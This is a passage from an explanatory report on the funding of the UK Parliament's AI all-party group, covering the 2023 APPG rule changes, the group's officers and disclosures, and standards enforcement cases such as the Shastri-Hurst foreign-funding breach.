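The finding has little bearing on the argument about buying access. The law does not cover contact with backbench MPs and peers, the people a sponsor is most likely to meet at an APPG. Nor does it cover choosing speakers, drafting reports or selling seats on a board. It also excludes companies that lobby for themselves, and Transparency International UK estimated that the register covered only 4 per cent of lobbyists. The Centre could have shaped every meeting of the AI group to please its funders and still have received the same decision, though the Registrar found nothing to suggest that it had.

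The blockchain group had already attracted attention that February over Phoenix Community Capital, a crypto company that had disappeared. Phoenix had given the group £5,000 in 2022, according to CoinGeek. The donation does not show that the Centre had any dealings with Phoenix. A new blockchain group first met on 13 September 2023, with the British Blockchain Association as its secretariat instead of the Centre, according to the Association's *About The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Blockchain Technologies*.

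### Criticism of the AI group itself

Published criticism of the AI group's own funding seems very scarce. openDemocracy did not name the group in its main article or its briefing, and Transparency International UK did not name it in its submission. They criticised APPGs in general or other groups.

Some of the details openDemocracy reported concern other APPGs but are easy to misread as being about the AI group. It reported that a US-UK defence AI company had paid more than £69,000 towards the running of the APPG on technology and national security. It also named Deloitte and PwC, two of the AI group's longest-standing payers, as funders of the APPG on corporate governance.

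The general argument still applies in part to the AI group. Most of its known payers are companies with an interest in AI policy, and sponsors have had a formal role in discussing its programme. But there seems to be no evidence that any payer secured a topic, speaker or recommendation by paying, whereas for the bioethanol group openDemocracy could point to a report, the company that paid for it and the staff who helped to write it.

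## What the 2023–24 rule changes require, and what they changed for the AI group

In July 2023 the House of Commons approved new rules for APPGs. They put extra duties on groups that receive outside benefits worth more than £1,500 a year and ban secretariats that foreign governments provide or fund. Companies may still pay for a secretariat. The AI group cut its officers from at least 16 to four. The new rules had less effect on what the public can learn about its funding, because the group had named its payers since 2020.

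### From the proposals to the vote

The House of Commons Committee on Standards published its final proposals on 5 April 2023, two and a half years after it began its inquiry. It saw little risk in groups that received no outside benefits, so it proposed light rules for every group and stricter ones for those that did receive them.

People who sent evidence told the Committee that chairs and officers relied on outside secretariats. Because of this reliance, the Committee found little support for restricting commercially funded secretariats, and it did not restrict them. One of the people who sent this evidence was Lord Cromwell, a crossbench peer who is now on the AI group's list of members.

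The Committee on Standards' *Second Special Report* (2023) published the Government's reply on 6 July, and the Commons debated the proposals on 19 July. In the debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, most of the MPs who objected to the new rules supported the parts about money. Tim Loughton, a Conservative who chaired nine groups, called the measures on financial transparency essential but disliked the limits on officers. He said that a group with only four officers might represent just two parties, and that a cap of six groups per MP would make him give up some he thought useful.

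Martin Vickers, another Conservative, feared that groups on rare diseases would struggle to find 20 members. Sir Christopher Chope pointed out that if one of the four officers became a minister, the group would have to hold a formal meeting to elect another before it could carry on. Alistair Carmichael, a Liberal Democrat, argued on behalf of the smaller parties, which have no automatic right to select committee seats and so depend more on APPGs to be heard. Labour's Jon Trickett thought the bigger problem was companies' power to buy access, and had resigned from every APPG he belonged to.

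Chris Bryant, the Committee's chair, replied that two members of staff could not properly oversee 762 groups and that one MP was an officer of 88. Sir Peter Bottomley identified himself as that MP and defended his groups. Bryant also said that a PR or lobbying company running a secretariat had a commercial interest in creating groups to keep itself in business. The new rules nevertheless treat a lobbying firm's secretariat much like a charity's, except that a consultancy must make information about its clients available.

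MPs had little time to study the details because the Committee had published its revised *Guide to the Rules* and agreed the transitional arrangements only the day before. Chope complained that the office supplying MPs with documents had just one copy of the guide to give him, and Bottomley said he would vote against the motion. Bryant promised that the Committee would look at the transition again in September, and the House approved the motion without a vote. It adopted the Committee's April draft of the rules unchanged.

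The ban on foreign government secretariats was due to start on 16 October 2023. The extra rules for groups above £1,500 would apply from 31 March 2024, and the other rules from that date or a group's first annual general meeting after 16 October, whichever came first. The Committee planned to check groups in April and remove those that had not complied. The Bench Report, a podcast that draws on a House of Commons Library briefing, gives a later date for the full rules, the start of the new Parliament in 2024, so the Committee may have relaxed the timetable. The difference hardly matters for the AI group, because it ceased to exist in May 2024 and started again that October.

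Bryant told MPs that the Committee expected the rules to lead to fewer groups. The number fell by about 29 per cent, from 762 at the time of the debate to 543 before Parliament dissolved in May 2024. The new rules are the most likely cause, although some MPs may have let groups lapse as the election approached.

### The two tiers

The table sets out the main duties in each tier.

| | All groups | Groups with outside benefits above £1,500 in a calendar year |
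|---|---|---|
| Officers | Exactly four, with at least two MPs, one member of a governing party and one of the main opposition party | The same four, who are jointly liable for the extra rules |
| Members | At least 20 MPs and peers | The same |
| Quorum for the annual meeting | Five MPs or peers | Eight, not counting the chair of the meeting |
| Chair of the annual meeting | No special rule | An MP from outside the group, nominated by the Speaker |
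| Yearly documents | An income and expenditure statement | Also an annual report and a statement on checks for foreign government money |

An MP may be an officer of no more than six groups. The cap does not cover peers.

Benefits in kind count towards the £1,500 threshold, so a group can face the stricter rules without handling any money. Loughton gave the example of the children's group. The National Children's Bureau acted as its secretariat for free and sometimes paid to hire a room. The AI group's registered benefit for 2024–25 was worth at least 60 times the threshold, and the one for 2026 at least 33 times.

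Joint liability means that the House can hold any of the four officers responsible for the whole of a breach, but it applies only to the extra rules. The chair is responsible for everything else. Rule 10 of the House of Commons' *The Code of Conduct together with the Guide to the Rules* also requires the chair to make sure that the secretariat follows the rules.

Joint liability is weaker for the AI group because two of its four officers are peers. The Commons can act against the two MPs, but the Committee left the House of Lords to decide whether to hold peers to the rules.

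### The AI group's officers and meetings

Fifteen of the AI group's officers left on 13 December 2023, according to Parallel Parliament. The chair, the Conservative MP Stephen Metcalfe, stayed. Two new vice-chairs, Labour's Dawn Butler and the Conservative Dean Russell, joined on 24 January 2024. Parallel Parliament counts four officers at that point but names only these three. The fourth was probably Lord Clement-Jones, now a co-chair.

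Loughton's worry about party balance was partly justified here. The 15 who left included two Scottish National Party MPs, two crossbench peers and the Bishop of Oxford, and the three officers named after the change were all Conservative or Labour. Bryant had replied that a group's registered members would show that it was cross-party. The AI group's membership does that fairly well. The Big Innovation Centre's June 2026 brochure lists 43 MPs and peers besides the officers, more than twice the minimum. They come from several parties and the crossbenches, and at least five are former officers, including Lord Janvrin and Baroness Kramer.

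The current officers only just meet the rules. Allison Gardner and Butler are the two MPs that a group needs among its officers. Lord Ranger of Northwood is the only Conservative, so if he left, the group would have to replace him with another member of the main opposition party.

The brochure also names two "honorary" vice-chairs, Lord Taylor of Warwick and Baroness Uddin, both non-affiliated peers. The limit of four applies to registered officers, and the rules approved in 2023 do not mention honorary posts. The titles are therefore compatible with the limit if the group has not registered either peer as an officer. But the Centre lists all six people under the heading "APPG AI Officers", so a reader could easily think all six are accountable for the group.

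The stricter rules also affect the group's annual meetings. The first in the new Parliament was on 21 October 2024, the day the registered benefit began, so the extra rules first clearly applied to the meeting on 26 January 2026. It needed an outside chair and eight other MPs or peers. The APPG for Events' *Minutes* (2026) describe a meeting of this kind, at which the outside chair asked for nominations and the members elected four officers. That group also agreed to keep Davies Tanner as its secretariat and recorded that others partly funded it.

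Under the text that the House approved, any meeting with an outside speaker, such as an evidence meeting, is a formal meeting and needs a week's public notice and at least five MPs or peers. In theory, then, a secretariat cannot hold an event in a group's name if only one parliamentarian attends alongside the speakers and sponsors.

### What the group must disclose about money

The duty to name a secretariat's funders was not new for the AI group. If the money passes through a consultancy, the group must register the original source, so a company cannot hide its funding by paying through a lobbying firm.

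The rules are less clear about a secretariat that covers its own costs, as the Centre may be doing in 2026. The text approved in 2023 does not specify when income from partnerships connected with a group counts as third-party funding for the secretariat. For instance, a company could buy a seat on the Advisory Board, and the Centre could treat the fee as general income and later spend it on running the group. Whether the group should then name the company depends on how one reads "funding".

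The rule that only officers may have access to a group's funds also has little effect on the AI group, because sponsors pay the Centre. Dr Neil Shastri-Hurst, a Conservative MP, described the same arrangement to the Committee on Standards (2025) at the defence technology group, which he had chaired. Its secretariat sold partnerships in two tiers, and he did not regard the partners' payments as the group's funds. On this view, officers can comply with the rule without controlling most of the money that companies pay in connection with their group.

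Every group must produce an income and expenditure statement, even if it has nothing to report. Groups already had to provide accounts on request, but Deidre Brock of the Scottish National Party told the House that half of the 190 groups openDemocracy had approached failed to do so. The AI group must also produce an annual report on its work.

It is unclear where the AI group publishes these documents. The Centre's brochure describes the group's resources as "Reports, transcripts, videos, and photo albums" and does not mention accounts or an annual report. Those could be elsewhere on the group's website, so their absence from the brochure is not evidence of a breach.

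Even with both documents, a reader could not work out how much each payer gave, because the new rules still do not require disclosure of the amount from each of a secretariat's funders. The 2023 text also does not require a secretariat to publish its accounts or its agreements with sponsors, so a reader cannot check what the Centre promised each payer in return.

Groups must publish a list of their parliamentary and external members, according to the House of Commons Commission's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2024). The AI group's brochure lists its parliamentary members and Advisory Board but does not show who pays.

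### Foreign governments and enforcement

In January 2022 Transparency International UK found at least two APPGs sponsored by foreign governments and five more whose funding was unknown. It welcomed the Committee's proposed ban on foreign government secretariats but wanted further measures against inducements to MPs. A group may still accept other benefits from a foreign government if it registers them.

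Officers must also check whether a foreign government is the "eventual funder" of a secretariat, which can mean finding out who owns a payer. None of the AI group's 19 payers in 2024–25 was itself a foreign government, and the ban does not cover British public bodies such as Innovate UK. But officers cannot make this check from a list of company names alone, as Shastri-Hurst discovered.

Shastri-Hurst left checks on the paying partners to his group's secretariat, a company set up for the purpose, which mainly looked them up at Companies House. The secretariat missed that the Israeli government controlled one partner, RUK Advanced Systems. When the link came to light, he reported himself, returned the payment and resigned as chair. He told the Committee that he had overlooked an advice note he was sent in December 2024 about such checks.

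The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards, Daniel Greenberg, counted 43 breaches, according to *Dr Neil Shastri-Hurst* (2025), a summary of the Commissioner's findings on the website Beyond the Vote. Forty-two were failures to carry out checks and one was the acceptance of foreign government money. The Standards Committee, of which Shastri-Hurst is himself a member, found a single breach and recommended a written apology, according to Beyond the Vote's *4th Report* (2025). Greenberg thought officers had to do the checks themselves. The Committee decided they could delegate the work but not the responsibility, and admitted that the rules were ambiguous.

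The breach concerned the source of one partner's money. Shastri-Hurst said he knew of no rule against charging in tiers, and the Committee did not find that the tiers broke one. Selling companies different levels of involvement in a group therefore still seems to be allowed, which matters for the AI group because the Centre sells such packages. If a similar problem with foreign money arose in the AI group, the Commissioner would probably look first to Gardner, the only MP among its co-chairs.

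The Commissioner can also settle a less serious breach without referring it to the Committee if the MP admits it and puts it right, a procedure called rectification. He did this in November 2025 with the MP Dan Carden, after another group's officers failed to carry out proper checks. The Commissioner concluded that the officers had not understood the rules well enough and that the failure was inadvertent.

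Some earlier cases began with complaints about groups. In February 2022, Greenberg's predecessor opened an inquiry into a claim that the boxing group had not supplied its secretariat's client list within 28 days, according to the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Rectification*. Greenberg opened an inquiry into the education group in April 2023, and it ended in a rectification for Marcus Fysh MP. Both cases fell under the old rules, and none of the cases here involved the AI group.

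After the Shastri-Hurst case, the Committee on Standards promised to review the clarity of the APPG rules in 2026. It can make minor changes itself, but larger ones need the House's approval. By the summer there was no sign of an amendment. In a written answer of 21 May, published on Parallel Parliament, Nick Smith quoted the current guide's ban on foreign government secretariats on behalf of the House of Commons Commission. The Committee's latest news, in July, was about individual MPs and the standards process.

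Greenberg's advice notes do not fill the gap. He told MPs in the Committee on Standards' *Work of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards* (2026) that the notes explain the rules without adding to them, and that MPs may disagree with them. Before a review of the Code of Conduct, he was going through all the notes to recommend which should become part of the code or its guide.
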